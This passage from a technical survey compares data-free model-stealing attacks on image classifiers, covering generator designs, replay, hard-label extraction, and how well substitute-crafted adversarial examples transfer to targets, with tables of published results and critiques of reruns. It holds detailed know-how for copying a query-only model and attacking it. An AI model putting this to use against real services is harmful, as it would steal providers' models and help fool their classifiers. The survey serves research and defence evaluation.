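Removing this term raises the share of failed attacks on CIFAR-10 from 0.74% to 6.22%. On both SVHN and CIFAR-10, removing it weakened the attack more than removing either of the substitute's two extra losses. The paper doesn't report how the target's labels changed, so the test shows that the term helps but doesn't confirm that it works by balancing those labels.

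The paper divides the entropy by $K$, so its maximum is $(\log K)/K$, or 0.230 for ten classes and 0.046 for 100. This could weaken the term when there are many classes. If the code does the same, the attacker should give the term more weight on CIFAR-100.

Small batches can also leave out some classes. Zhang and colleagues draw the requested classes at random, so a batch of 256 would miss about 8 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes on average, and about 55 of Tiny-ImageNet's 200. They use batches of 1,024 for these datasets, which lowers the average to almost none for CIFAR-100 and about one for Tiny-ImageNet.

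### Making each noise vector count

A generator can produce images whose labels are evenly distributed across classes and still make only one picture per class. Wang and colleagues address this more directly by requiring that the generator's input noise can be recovered from the image.

Their generator is a single network for all classes. It turns the requested class into a learned vector and computes two further vectors from it, $\sigma$ and $\mu$. Each of the generator's five upsampling blocks then scales and shifts its output with them:

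$$x_t = \operatorname{DeConv}(x_{t-1})\cdot\sigma + \mu.$$

The class therefore influences every stage of the image. Adding a class requires only another learned vector, whereas DaST needs another branch.

A separate network, $R$, looks at the finished image and tries to recover the noise $z$ and the class. The generator and $R$ train together to reduce the error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \|z_r - z\|_1 + \text{cross-entropy for the class},$$

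where $z_r$ is the recovered noise. If two noise vectors led to the same image, $R$ could not recover both, so the loss penalises mode collapse within a class. A generator could still satisfy it by hiding the noise in a faint pattern that $R$ can read but that makes no difference to the target. Nothing in the loss requires the images to differ in ways that matter for classification.

A third loss lowers the cosine similarity between the substitute's outputs for images of different classes. The substitute also trains on adversarial examples, which are made from the generated images and lie closer to the class boundaries.

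Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured untargeted attack success.

| Version | MNIST, soft | CIFAR-100, soft | MNIST, hard | CIFAR-100, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and class fed in together | 29.42% | 8.27% | 13.84% | 4.27% |
| + class at every stage | 49.18% | 21.38% | 20.85% | 12.66% |
| + recovery of noise and class | 55.21% | 26.31% | 24.91% | 15.99% |
| + separation of classes | 62.82% | 31.27% | 28.20% | 19.94% |
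| + adversarial examples | 66.31% | 35.48% | 31.74% | 23.48% |

Feeding the class into every stage helps most, which suggests that control over labels was the bigger problem. But the new generator starts from a weak baseline, since DaST beat it until Wang and colleagues added the separation loss. DaST scored 58.86% on the same MNIST target with soft labels and 27.39% on the CIFAR-100 target. The order in which the parts were added also matters, because a part added late has less room to improve the result.

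### Forgetting, and replay as a remedy

Variety within each batch doesn't help the substitute remember earlier batches. Binici and colleagues explain why competition between the generator and the student makes forgetting likely. Suppose the generator finds the images on which teacher and student disagree most, and the student then learns to match the teacher on them. The generator now has to produce different images to find disagreement. If the student trains only on these new images, nothing in its training preserves its earlier answers.

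One illustration of this uses points on a plane that a teacher sorts into red, green and blue. The substitute learns the green region early but no longer recognises it after training on the third set of generated points. Forgetting is thus built into the contest between the generator and the substitute, while collapse happens only if the substitute is too slow to push the generator elsewhere.

One remedy is to keep a memory bank of past images and mix a batch from it into each training step. On MNIST, the bank raised the student's accuracy only from 98.2% to 98.3%, but accuracy fluctuated less during training, which helps anyone who has no test data for choosing the best version of the student.

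*Momentum Adversarial Distillation* (2022) proposes a remedy that needs no stored images. It keeps a second generator whose weights $\bar\phi$ are a running average of the first one's,

$$\bar\phi \leftarrow a\bar\phi + (1-a)\phi,$$

with $a$ between 0 and 1. The averaged generator changes slowly and partly preserves older versions, and the student trains on images from both. This suits distillation better than an attack, because every image from the averaged generator would cost a new query. Stored images already have their labels.

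*MAZE* uses experience replay. In each round, the substitute trains on five new batches and then ten old ones. Kariyappa and colleagues found that replay raised accuracy by 7.3% on average, about twice the gain they got from exact gradients. They add that replay discourages the generator from returning to old images, because the substitute still matches the target on those images.

Replay also gives the substitute three times as many updates per round, so part of the 7.3% difference may come from the extra training, which might have helped even on recent images alone. DFME reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10 without replay, so forgetting doesn't always prevent a good result.

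More replay can lower accuracy. *CaBaGe* tested different numbers of replayed batches. For a VGG-16 target trained on SVHN, accuracy fell steadily as the number rose. For the simple MNIST target, DisGUIDE's accuracy rose and then fell. The substitute may have started to memorise the stored images. Ordinary replay also preserves any imbalance in the stored labels. If nine tenths of the stored images are frogs, so are nine tenths of the replayed ones.

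### CaBaGe: balancing with the target's own labels

CaBaGe builds on DisGUIDE by keeping a memory bank for each class and storing each image according to the label the target gave it. All the banks have the same capacity, and the attacker draws equally from each. The classes are therefore balanced by the target's labels rather than the substitute's. This balancing needs no gradient because it affects only which stored images the substitute is trained on. When a bank is full, new images tend to replace those that are easy for the substitutes.

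The attack also uses eight generators, each making an eighth of every batch. If one produces too many images of a class, the others can compensate. Using eight generators adds almost no computation, because the total number of images stays the same. On CIFAR-100, accuracy peaked at eight generators and fell slightly with sixteen.

Before each query, the generators make 1,000 images and the attacker sends only 250. The attacker picks an equal number from each class, as judged by the substitutes, and prefers images on which the substitutes disagree. If a class has too few images, the attacker fills half of the missing places with the remaining images that the substitutes disagree on most and the other half with random ones.

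With hard labels, the attacker starts without knowing how many classes there are, and adds an output to the substitutes and a new memory bank whenever the target returns a new class. *CaBaGe* presents this setting as new, but Beetham and colleagues had already tried it in one of their Dual Student tests. Balancing cannot help with a class that the target never returns, because that class has no bank and no output. The attack therefore treats the classes it has found as the complete list.

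The next table shows the substitute's accuracy as Rosenthal and his co-authors added the parts to a version of DisGUIDE with the same amount of replay. The MNIST classifier in the first row is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network without convolutions. Query budgets range from 25,000 for MNIST to 2 million for CIFAR-100.

| Target | DisGUIDE | + balanced replay | + eight generators | + selected queries |
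|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 11.35% | 48.58% | 54.32% | 54.94% |
| MNIST, AlexNet | 74.10% | 71.64% | 82.54% | 86.08% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 88.37% | 86.67% | 83.63% | 84.14% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 22.04% | 28.78% | 28.25% | 26.34% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 34.71% | 38.99% | 43.00% | 43.75% |

The first row shows label imbalance most clearly. Balanced replay alone corrected a substitute that had been predicting "1" for every input, so the target must have returned other classes at least occasionally. Balanced replay made less difference elsewhere. In the 13 main comparisons, it produced four statistically significant improvements and one significant loss. Adding several generators made results significantly better than DisGUIDE in eight of the 13. The full attack was better in ten and worse only on the VGG-16 target for SVHN.

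Adding query selection to an otherwise identical method raised average accuracy in seven of the 13 tests and lowered it in six. The evidence for this step is therefore weaker than it appears from the count of ten.

With larger query budgets, CaBaGe's biggest gain was on CIFAR-100 with soft labels. It reached 75.96% accuracy, compared with 69.47% for DisGUIDE using the same 10 million queries. The target model's accuracy was 77.52%. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are easier to keep balanced, the gain was only 0.34 points with soft labels and 1.35 with hard labels.

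### MetaDFME: slowing the generator down

Replay doesn't limit how quickly the generator changes. DisGUIDE uses replay, and its accuracy still swung widely when Nguyen and colleagues reran it. MetaDFME also uses replay, but in each round it trains a temporary copy of the generator and moves the permanent generator only part of the way towards that copy. This is meant to let the permanent generator learn what useful images have in common across rounds, while the copy adapts to the current substitutes. The method comes from meta-learning, which trains a network so that it can adapt to a new task in a few further training steps.

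To measure steadiness, they tested the substitute every 200 rounds and averaged the results over each quarter of the budget. These figures are for CIFAR-10 with hard labels and include 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the 10 million queries | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 41.90% ± 3.48 | 54.39% ± 5.50 |
| Second quarter | 61.20% ± 2.01 | 76.37% ± 0.46 |
| Third quarter | 73.40% ± 0.80 | 81.52% ± 0.25 |
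| Last quarter | 80.94% ± 0.73 | 82.95% ± 0.35 |

The intervals describe the average, so they are much narrower than the swings between individual tests. If Nguyen and colleagues calculated them in the usual way, with about 49 tests in each quarter, the standard deviation in the second quarter was about 7 points for DisGUIDE and 1.6 for MetaDFME. By the last quarter, these had fallen to about 2.6 and 1.3. An attacker who has to stop early therefore benefits most from MetaDFME.

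A wide interval can also come from steady improvement, which probably explains part of MetaDFME's ± 5.50 in the first quarter. An attack that learns slowly looks stable. DFME had the narrowest interval of the three attacks on CIFAR-100 in the third quarter, but its average accuracy was only 22.23%.

The result depends on how many steps the temporary copy takes. With one step, MetaDFME reached 81.00%, slightly below DisGUIDE's 81.82%, which makes sense because moving part of the way along a single step is much like ordinary training with a smaller step. Two steps gave 85.24% and five gave 83.22%, while the running time rose from 3.7 hours with one step to 6.5 with five. These differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them, since DisGUIDE's own hard-label results on CIFAR-10 had varied by almost two points either way. Nguyen and colleagues also infer the smaller shift from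 the steadier accuracy, without comparing the generated images from one round to the next. They acknowledge they don't yet know what the shared features are, or whether every dataset has them.

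## What is lost when the target returns only a label

Nguyen and colleagues measured the swings in accuracy in attacks on models that return only hard labels. With hard labels, each answer gives the substitute less to learn from, and extra queries no longer give the attacker a useful estimate of the target's gradient.

### Why gradient estimation fails

MAZE and DFME estimate the gradient by moving an image a distance of 0.001 and measuring how the disagreement between the substitute and the target changes. With soft labels, the disagreement nearly always changes a little, but a hard label changes only if the step crosses a boundary between classes, and few images lie that close to one. Zhou and colleagues' adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 photographs were about a thousand times as long, and many still left the target's answer unchanged.

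Suppose the target and substitute each assign an image probabilities for "cat" and "dog". The attacker queries the target with an image $x$ and a slightly shifted copy, and for each one measures disagreement by summing the absolute differences between the two models' outputs. If the target returns only a label, the attacker has to treat the answer "cat" as the probabilities (1, 0).

| Query | Target | Substitute | Disagreement, soft label | Disagreement, hard label |
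|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.600, 0.400) | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| $x + 0.001u$ | (0.702, 0.298) | (0.601, 0.399) | 0.202 | 0.798 |

The soft labels give a slope of 2, so the generator should move the image along $u$, but the hard labels give a slope of −2, so it moves the image the opposite way. The −2 comes entirely from the substitute, whose score for "cat" rose slightly, so the attacker could have calculated it without sending the second query.

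When a step does cross a boundary, the hard label can make the estimated slope far too large. If the target's probability for "cat" fell from 0.5005 to 0.4995, with the same substitute outputs, soft labels would give a slope of 4. The hard label would switch to "dog" and give a slope of 402. A few estimates like this could outweigh all the others in a batch.

DFME can still learn something from hard labels, because its estimates contain a noisy version of the substitute's own gradient. That may be why its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only about 20 points when Beetham and colleagues tested it with hard labels and a more suitable loss function.

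### How much the attacks lose

DaST doesn't estimate the target's gradient, so it should avoid this problem. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests, it did much worse with hard labels than with probabilities.

| Measure | MNIST, soft | MNIST, hard | CIFAR-10, soft | CIFAR-10, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute accuracy | 97.82% | 83.95% | 25.15% | 20.35% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 69.76% | 35.74% | 39.63% | 22.65% |
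| BIM, untargeted | 96.36% | 64.61% | 59.71% | 28.42% |
| PGD, untargeted | 53.99% | 23.22% | 29.10% | 17.80% |
| BIM, targeted | 57.22% | 29.18% | 20.22% | 15.26% |

The adversarial changes were almost the same size in both settings, so their size doesn't explain the drop. The MNIST result is more convincing because both substitutes had learned the task reasonably well. On CIFAR-10 neither had learned much, and DaST's results there vary widely between runs. When the same researchers attacked a live digit service, hard labels did better than soft ones, so the size of the gap may depend a good deal on the target and the run.

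Zhang and colleagues found much smaller gaps in most of their tests. The table shows how many percentage points soft labels added to the success rate of untargeted BIM.

| Attack | MNIST, 20,000 queries | MNIST, 10 million queries | CIFAR-10, 250,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 2.1 | 20.0 | 0.3 |
| DFME | 1.3 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.6 | not tested | 0.1 |

For the two older attacks, the gaps are small because the query budgets are small. At DFME's usual settings, 20,000 queries allow only 11 rounds of training, too few for more detailed answers from the target to make much difference. With 10 million queries, both attacks show a large gap.

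Zhang and colleagues' own attack already has an untargeted success rate so close to 100% that soft labels can hardly improve it. Soft labels have more room to help in targeted attacks, but the results are mixed. Hard labels did slightly better on CIFAR-10, while soft labels raised the success rate of targeted BIM from 28.71% to 36.82% on MNIST and from 46.88% to 56.15% on CIFAR-100.

The loss probably also depends on the method, since hard labels affect only the substitute in this attack and not the generator. But that alone can make the substitute less accurate. Shi and colleagues' diffusion images didn't depend on the target's answers either, and their substitute was still clearly more accurate with soft labels.

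I therefore think the small gaps reflect the evaluation more than hard labels in general. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviews 44 papers on copying image classifiers and reports that every paper comparing labels with probabilities found probabilities better for the substitute.

### Wang: rebuilding soft labels from distances

Near a class boundary, a small step often changes the hard label, so queries there are informative. In *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, Wang (2021) uses such queries to rebuild soft labels, reasoning that an image close to the boundary with another class should get a higher probability for that class.

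Take an image $x$ that the target puts in class $m$. The attacker picks an image from another class, $n$, and searches along the line between the two for the point where the label changes to $n$. From that point, the attacker tries $Q$ small random steps $u_q$ and averages them:

$$g = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sigma_q u_q.$$

Here $\sigma_q$ is 1 if the step lands in class $n$ and −1 otherwise. The average points into class $n$, roughly at right angles to the boundary. The attacker moves slightly in that direction and then searches back towards $x$, which usually gives a boundary point closer to $x$. Repeating this gives an estimate of the shortest distance, $r_n$, from $x$ to class $n$.

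Wang then turns the distances into scores:

$$a_n = \frac{1/r_n}{R^2}\;\;(n \neq m), \qquad a_m = \frac{1}{R}, \qquad R = \sum_{i\neq m}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

For example, suppose there are only three classes and an image of an 8 is at distance 2 from the nines and 4 from the ones. Then $R = 0.75$, and the scores are about 1.33 for "8", 0.89 for "9" and 0.44 for "1". Dividing them by 0.3, as Wang does, and applying softmax gives probabilities of 78%, 18% and 4%.

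Wang first tested these labels on real training images. On CIFAR-10, a student trained with them reached 78.30% accuracy. Training with the target's actual probabilities gave 77.81%, training without the target gave 77.28%, and training with labels built from random distances gave 77.04%. The rebuilt labels therefore seem to contain real information, though the differences are small because every student also learned from the correct classes.

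For the data-free version, Wang starts from noise and repeatedly pushes each image away from its nearest boundary, assuming that training images lie further from boundaries than noise does. On MNIST, the images gradually come to look like digits. The students reached 96.54% accuracy on MNIST, 72.31% on Fashion-MNIST and 59.46% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.33%, 91.63% and 79.30% for the targets. Training on plain noise gave only 13.53% on CIFAR-10. Adding shifted, mirrored and rotated copies of the images accounted for much of the CIFAR-10 result, since accuracy was 37.58% without them.

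The method needs a very large number of queries. Wang makes 8,000 images per class and uses 5,000 queries per image to measure the distances. For ten classes, that is 400 million queries, excluding those used to create the images. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* puts the total at 4 billion, 500 times the query budget of its own attack, DFMS-HL.

### DFHL-RS: copying a target's robustness

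Yuan and colleagues' attack, DFHL-RS, also queries the target near class boundaries, but it uses the substitute to find them. It raises the entropy of the substitute's output on each stored image before sending the image to the target, so each finished image takes one query instead of thousands.

Yuan and colleagues' target was a robust classifier, which they had trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. They compared several kinds of query and used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, to measure robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after an attack has altered them.

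| Classifier | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 82.57% | 47.91% | 56.76% | 26.84% |
| Substitute, high-entropy images | 77.86% | 39.51% | 51.94% | 19.30% |
| Substitute, images moved towards equal probabilities | 74.24% | 34.41% | 39.25% | 14.94% |
| Substitute, adversarial training on generated images | 36.15% | 11.43% | 20.22% | 8.74% |

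The first substitute became robust without adversarial training of its own. This makes sense if a robust classifier keeps its boundaries further from real images, because a substitute that learns those boundaries gets the same distance. Adversarial training on the generated images worked far worse. But a more robust target didn't always produce a more robust substitute. When a different training method raised the target's robust accuracy to 52.19%, the substitute's fell to 37.73%.

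It isn't obvious why high-entropy images do better than images moved towards equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues argue that aiming for equal probabilities crowds the images into the spot where all the classes meet, while raising the entropy spreads them along the boundaries. They show this happening in a toy example with four classes. But the paper's formula for the first method lowers the KL divergence from the substitute's output to the uniform distribution $U$, and

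$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S(x)\,\|\,U) = \log K - H(S(x)).$$

Lowering this divergence is the same as raising the entropy, so the two formulas give identical steps. The code may compute the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,S(x))$, which penalises any class with a very low probability and would explain the crowding. The first method also limits how much each image can change. In a separate test that started from real photographs, adding such a limit to the high-entropy method lowered robust accuracy from 18.98% to 15.90%, while switching to the other objective lowered it only to 18.26%. Leaving these changes unlimited may therefore matter more for robustness than the choice of objective.

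Copying the target's robustness also makes the adversarial examples more effective. PGD examples made on this substitute, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, fooled the robust CIFAR-10 target 24.59% of the time. The success rate was 31.25% for examples made on the target itself and 24.33% for examples made on a robust classifier trained on the real CIFAR-10 images. It was 14.52% for DFMS-HL, about 10% for MAZE and about 9% for DFME. Training this substitute took 38.4 million queries.

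### Pei and colleagues: a few thousand queries

Pei and colleagues work with far smaller budgets: 5,000 queries on MNIST, 30,000 on CIFAR-10 and 200,000 on CIFAR-100. They train the generator itself to produce images near the substitute's boundaries:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}, \qquad \alpha = 5,\; \beta = 0.7.$$

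The first term is the usual cooperative loss for a requested class. The second is the variance of the substitute's probabilities across the classes, and the third encourages the generated images to differ from one another.

With ten classes, the variance term is 0.09 for an image that the substitute classifies with certainty, 0.04 for an even split between two classes, and 0 for an even split among all ten. A generator trained only to lower this term would concentrate its images where all the classes meet, so Pei and colleagues rely on the third term to spread them along the boundaries between classes.

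The attacker also gets more training data from each query by flipping or rotating images on which the target and substitute agree, then training on the new versions with the old labels. Pei and colleagues found that the target usually gave these versions the same label, so there is little need to query them. Images on which the two networks disagree are left unaltered and count five times as much in training.

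On CIFAR-10, the full method reached 43.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 31.2% without the term that spreads the images, to 38.8% without the flipped and rotated versions, and only to 41.9% without the variance term. Variety evidently contributes much more here than closeness to the boundary.

They also reran earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 with hard labels, allowing changes of up to 32/255 per pixel.

| Attack | Queries | Substitute accuracy | BIM, untargeted | BIM, targeted |
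|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | 30,000 | 43.86% | 76.51% | 31.88% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50,000 | 39.45% | 75.97% | 29.96% |
| IDEAL | 50,000 | 33.88% | 70.58% | 30.49% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1 million | 34.82% | 74.20% | 31.23% |

The new attack needs the fewest queries and gives the most accurate substitute, but its adversarial examples are hardly better than those from the other attacks. The untargeted success rates are also weak evidence of a good substitute. In the same tests, DFME's substitute was only 12.35% accurate, close to chance, yet its untargeted BIM examples fooled the target 48.99% of the time. Many changes of this size probably succeed just by disturbing the image.

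The rerun also casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' results. They had reported accuracy about 22 points higher and near-perfect untargeted success, with only 10,000 more queries and changes a quarter as large. The extra queries are unlikely to explain the difference, and both papers used a ResNet-34 target and a ResNet-18 substitute, so the more likely causes are differences in training settings or in how each group counted queries.

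### How much protection hiding probabilities gives

Copying a model that returns only labels takes more resources and produces a less accurate substitute, but it is still possible. DisGUIDE's substitute was about 11 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 when the attack used only hard labels. A better attack can make up for the missing probabilities. KOEnsAttack with only hard labels outperformed DFME with soft labels.

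Some services return probabilities but distort them to mislead anyone training a copy. *FlowGuard* (2026) notes that such defences don't prevent copying through hard labels. If the distortion leaves the top class unchanged, an attacker can ignore the probabilities and use only that class, so the defence can't offer more protection than returning only the label.

A service could go further and sometimes return the wrong class, though this would make it less useful to its customers. Pei and colleagues prove an upper bound on the queries needed to learn from such answers. If up to a quarter of the answers to any query are wrong, the bound is four times what it would be if errors were very rare. The theorem assumes that the attacker already has a learning method that works with correct answers, so it doesn't give a query count for a real image classifier.

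The choice of images can matter more than whether the target returns labels or probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy was 93.61%, using 45,000 hard labels and a substitute pretrained on ImageNet. The substitute reached 95.29% accuracy when they queried the target with its own training images, 89.43% with similar photographs from another collection and 77.10% with images generated by Stable Diffusion. Pretraining accounts for some of this accuracy, and the target's labels for its own training images are nearly the same as the correct ones. Still, hard labels were enough to train an accurate substitute when the attacker had the right images. Hiding probabilities should therefore protect a service most when attackers can't get suitable images.

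Hard labels can even reveal a network's weights. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes an attack on ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive. In theory, the attack can use hard labels to build a network equivalent to the target. It took several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 weights, whereas a ResNet-34 has about 21 million. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) reports that in deep networks, a neuron that is almost always active can block the attack until the attacker sees it switch off, which becomes exponentially harder as the number of layers grows.

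## How well the adversarial examples transfer to the target

After training a substitute on soft or hard labels, an attacker makes adversarial examples on it and tries them on the target. Zhang and colleagues call the substitute's accuracy and attack success "highly correlated" in their own training runs. But both rise as training goes on, so they would correlate within a run even if neither depended on the other. Their comparison with DFME on CIFAR-10 suggests a much weaker link. Their substitute was 18 points more accurate than DFME's, which reached 43.9%, but untargeted success rose only from 97.8% to 98.0%, though neither attack had much room left to improve.

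### Is a more accurate substitute a better one?

Pei and colleagues ran six attacks under similar conditions, which allows a more useful comparison. The target was a ResNet-34 that returned only hard labels, and the substitute was a ResNet-18. The table gives their results for PGD with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Query budgets ranged from 5,000 for their own attack to 500,000 for DFHL-RS, the attack by Yuan and colleagues.

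| Attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST, untargeted | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, untargeted | Fashion-MNIST, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 11.62% | 5.68% | 16.43% | 46.68% | 9.48% |
| DFME | 22.55% | 15.85% | 10.12% | 57.16% | 10.14% |
| IDEAL | 58.82% | 16.87% | 22.48% | 70.88% | 12.73% |
| DFHL-RS | 43.31% | 47.35% | 27.07% | 69.41% | 15.86% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64.42% | 39.19% | 46.95% | 80.98% | 21.33% |
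| Pei and colleagues | 80.24% | 50.21% | 54.95% | 81.33% | 21.60% |

More accurate substitutes usually give better attacks, but with large exceptions. On MNIST, IDEAL's substitute is 15 points more accurate than DFHL-RS's, yet IDEAL's attack succeeds about a third as often. DFHL-RS queries images near the class boundaries, which an adversarial example has to cross, so its substitute may approximate those boundaries better than its accuracy suggests.

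The pattern from CIFAR-10 also appears on Fashion-MNIST, where DFME's untargeted examples fool the target more than half the time even though its substitute does no better than guessing.

Targeted attacks are less likely than untargeted ones to succeed by chance. A change that ignores the target class can move an image into only one wrong class. If the attacker chooses targets equally often among nine wrong classes, such changes will produce the target class at most 1/9 of the time on average, or 11.1%. DaST and DFME both fall below this limit on Fashion-MNIST, so their targeted results are no evidence that the substitutes learned anything. The best two attacks reach about twice the limit. The limit is about 1% with 100 classes and 0.5% with 200.

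Pei and colleagues also measured how often each substitute agrees with the target on test images, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Two classifiers that agree on 40% of images, when chance would give 10%, have a kappa of 0.33. They recommend it as a more accurate measure of similarity than accuracy. On both datasets in the table, however, kappa ranks the six attacks in exactly the same order as accuracy does, so it predicts attack success no better.

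### How a poor classifier can have useful gradients

Accuracy depends on which class gets the highest score, while FGSM and PGD depend on how the scores change when the image changes, so a substitute can match the target in one respect and not the other. For example, if 20 is added to the "frog" logit of a perfect copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the copy labels nearly every photograph a frog and its accuracy drops to about 10%, but each logit still responds to each pixel exactly as before. If an attacker then changes a photograph of a truck to raise this copy's loss, the frog score will rise and the truck score will fall in both the copy and the target.

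Real substitutes make messier mistakes, but their gradients don't need to be very accurate either. Let $M(x)$ be the target's margin, the gap between its logit for the correct class and its highest logit for any other class. The target gets the image wrong once the margin falls below zero. For a small change $\delta$ of length $r$,

$$M(x+\delta) \approx M(x) - r\,\|\nabla M(x)\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the direction that lowers the margin fastest. Let $r^*$ be the length of change that an attacker with the target's own gradient would need. The substitute's direction then works if

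$$\cos\theta > \frac{r^*}{r}.$$

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of length about 1.74. If $r^*$ is 0.2, a cosine of 0.12 is enough, even though more than 98% of such a change, by squared length, does not lower the margin. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.018, so noise of the same size would usually fail on this image.

A targeted attack needs a better direction, because it has to raise one particular class above all the others.

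Researchers who run the target themselves can measure these angles directly. Beetham and colleagues made a similar measurement for the gradient that trains the generator, using both real CIFAR-10 test photographs and generated images. Measuring the gradient of the attacker's loss in the same way would show whether a substitute gives good directions for adversarial examples.

### KOEnsAttack's common test

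Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of attack success, testing KOEnsAttack, their attack based on two disagreeing substitutes, alongside six earlier attacks. They used four datasets and several targets, including a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches and is designed very differently from a convolutional network. Every attack used the same pair of substitutes, a VGG-13 and an Inception-v3. Only DFME received soft labels, and only DFMS-HL and STDatav2 used outside images.

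Every attack had 2 million queries on SVHN. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, KOEnsAttack had 3 million and the others had 8 million. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-34 and Tiny-ImageNet, KOEnsAttack had 4 million and the others had 10 million. The table shows how often targeted PGD succeeded.

| Attack | SVHN, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10, ViT | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
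|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 88.62% | 57.20% | 85.24% | 34.70% | 42.12% | 2.60% |
| DFMS-HL | 89.72% | 87.67% | 43.21% | 12.40% | 8.41% | 0.29% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17.26% | 27.38% | 27.22% | 12.05% | 11.81% | 0.02% |
| IDEAL | 14.40% | 36.81% | 31.81% | 12.78% | 9.26% | 0.15% |
| DisGUIDE | 75.15% | 69.46% | 95.32% | 31.56% | 57.20% | 1.03% |
| STDatav2 | 86.10% | 95.13% | 91.48% | 44.23% | 43.37% | 0.12% |
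| KOEnsAttack | 92.07% | 95.44% | 97.82% | 51.79% | 60.48% | 15.22% |

KOEnsAttack comes first in every column, usually with fewer queries, but its lead depends heavily on the target. On CIFAR-10 it beats DisGUIDE by 26 points against the VGG-19 and by 2.5 against the ResNet-34. DFMS-HL does twice as well against the VGG-19 as against the ResNet-34, while DFME does much worse. A paper that tested only one of these targets could give a misleading ranking.

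The transformer is much harder to attack. KOEnsAttack's targeted rate on CIFAR-10 falls from 97.82% to 51.79%, and the rates for three of the earlier attacks are barely above the 11.1% limit. Both substitutes are convolutional, which may explain much of the drop, but Yang and colleagues didn't try a transformer substitute. On CIFAR-100, KOEnsAttack reaches 32.35% against a transformer, a little over half its rate against the ResNet-34.

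The attacks' success rates differ less with untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10. Against the ResNet-34, KOEnsAttack succeeded 99.78% of the time, DisGUIDE 99.60% and DFME 97.14%. The gaps are much wider on Tiny-ImageNet, where KOEnsAttack succeeded 78.23% of the time, DFME 57.58% and DisGUIDE 39.35%.

One set of Tiny-ImageNet results looks like a failed run. For the attack by Zhang and colleagues, untargeted FGSM and BIM never succeeded, while PGD succeeded 8.48% of the time. A substitute that gives the same output for every image would produce this pattern. Its gradient is zero, so FGSM and BIM would leave the image unchanged, while PGD usually starts by adding random noise and would change nothing after that. If this explanation is right, 8.48% is how often random noise alone makes the target misclassify an image. KOEnsAttack's success rate was much higher, at 78.23%. The zeros also imply that the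 test excluded images the target already misclassified, since these would have counted as successes without any change.

### Three results for one attack

Zhang and colleagues had reported far better results for the same attack. In their hard-label test on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, untargeted PGD succeeded 99.41% of the time after 250,000 queries, compared with 52.90% after 8 million queries in the test by Yang and colleagues. Pei and colleagues reran the attack and got a third figure.

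| | Original | Rerun by Yang and colleagues | Rerun by Pei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | ResNet-18 | VGG-13 and Inception-v3 | ResNet-18 |
| Queries | 250,000 | 8 million | 50,000 |
| Largest change per pixel | 8/255 | not stated | 32/255 |
| Untargeted PGD | 99.41% | 52.90% | 78.16% |
| Targeted PGD | 72.27% | 27.22% | 27.93% |

The 52.90% is more surprising given the larger query budget, since extra queries should help or at least do no harm. An unusually small limit on the changes to the images can't explain it alone, because DisGUIDE reached 99.60% in the same test. The pair of substitutes is a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues tuned their attack for one ResNet-18, with a starting learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small. Yang and colleagues report training substitutes with a rate of 0.1 and weight decay, but don't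 say whether they changed these settings for the earlier attacks.

KOEnsAttack's ablation suggests that the rerun of the attack by Zhang and colleagues went badly. Against the VGG-19, KOEnsAttack without either of its two main additions reached 83.63% untargeted success, while the attack by Zhang and colleagues reached 57.17% with the same two substitutes.

None of this explains the lower result in the other rerun. Pei and colleagues used the original designs for the target, substitute and generator, along with the original batch size and learning rates. They also allowed changes four times as large, which should have made the attack easier.

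A difference in how the two groups counted queries might explain this result. Zhang and colleagues give 256 queries per epoch in their text, but their printed algorithm implies at least ten times as many, or 5,120 once the adversarial versions are included. A budget of 50,000 queries would allow about 195 epochs of training at 256 per epoch, but fewer than ten at 5,120. If Pei and colleagues counted every image, they would have stopped the attack long before the 400 epochs in the original paper. But this can't account for the 52.90%, because 8 million queries are enough for more than 1,500 epochs even at 5,120 per epoch.

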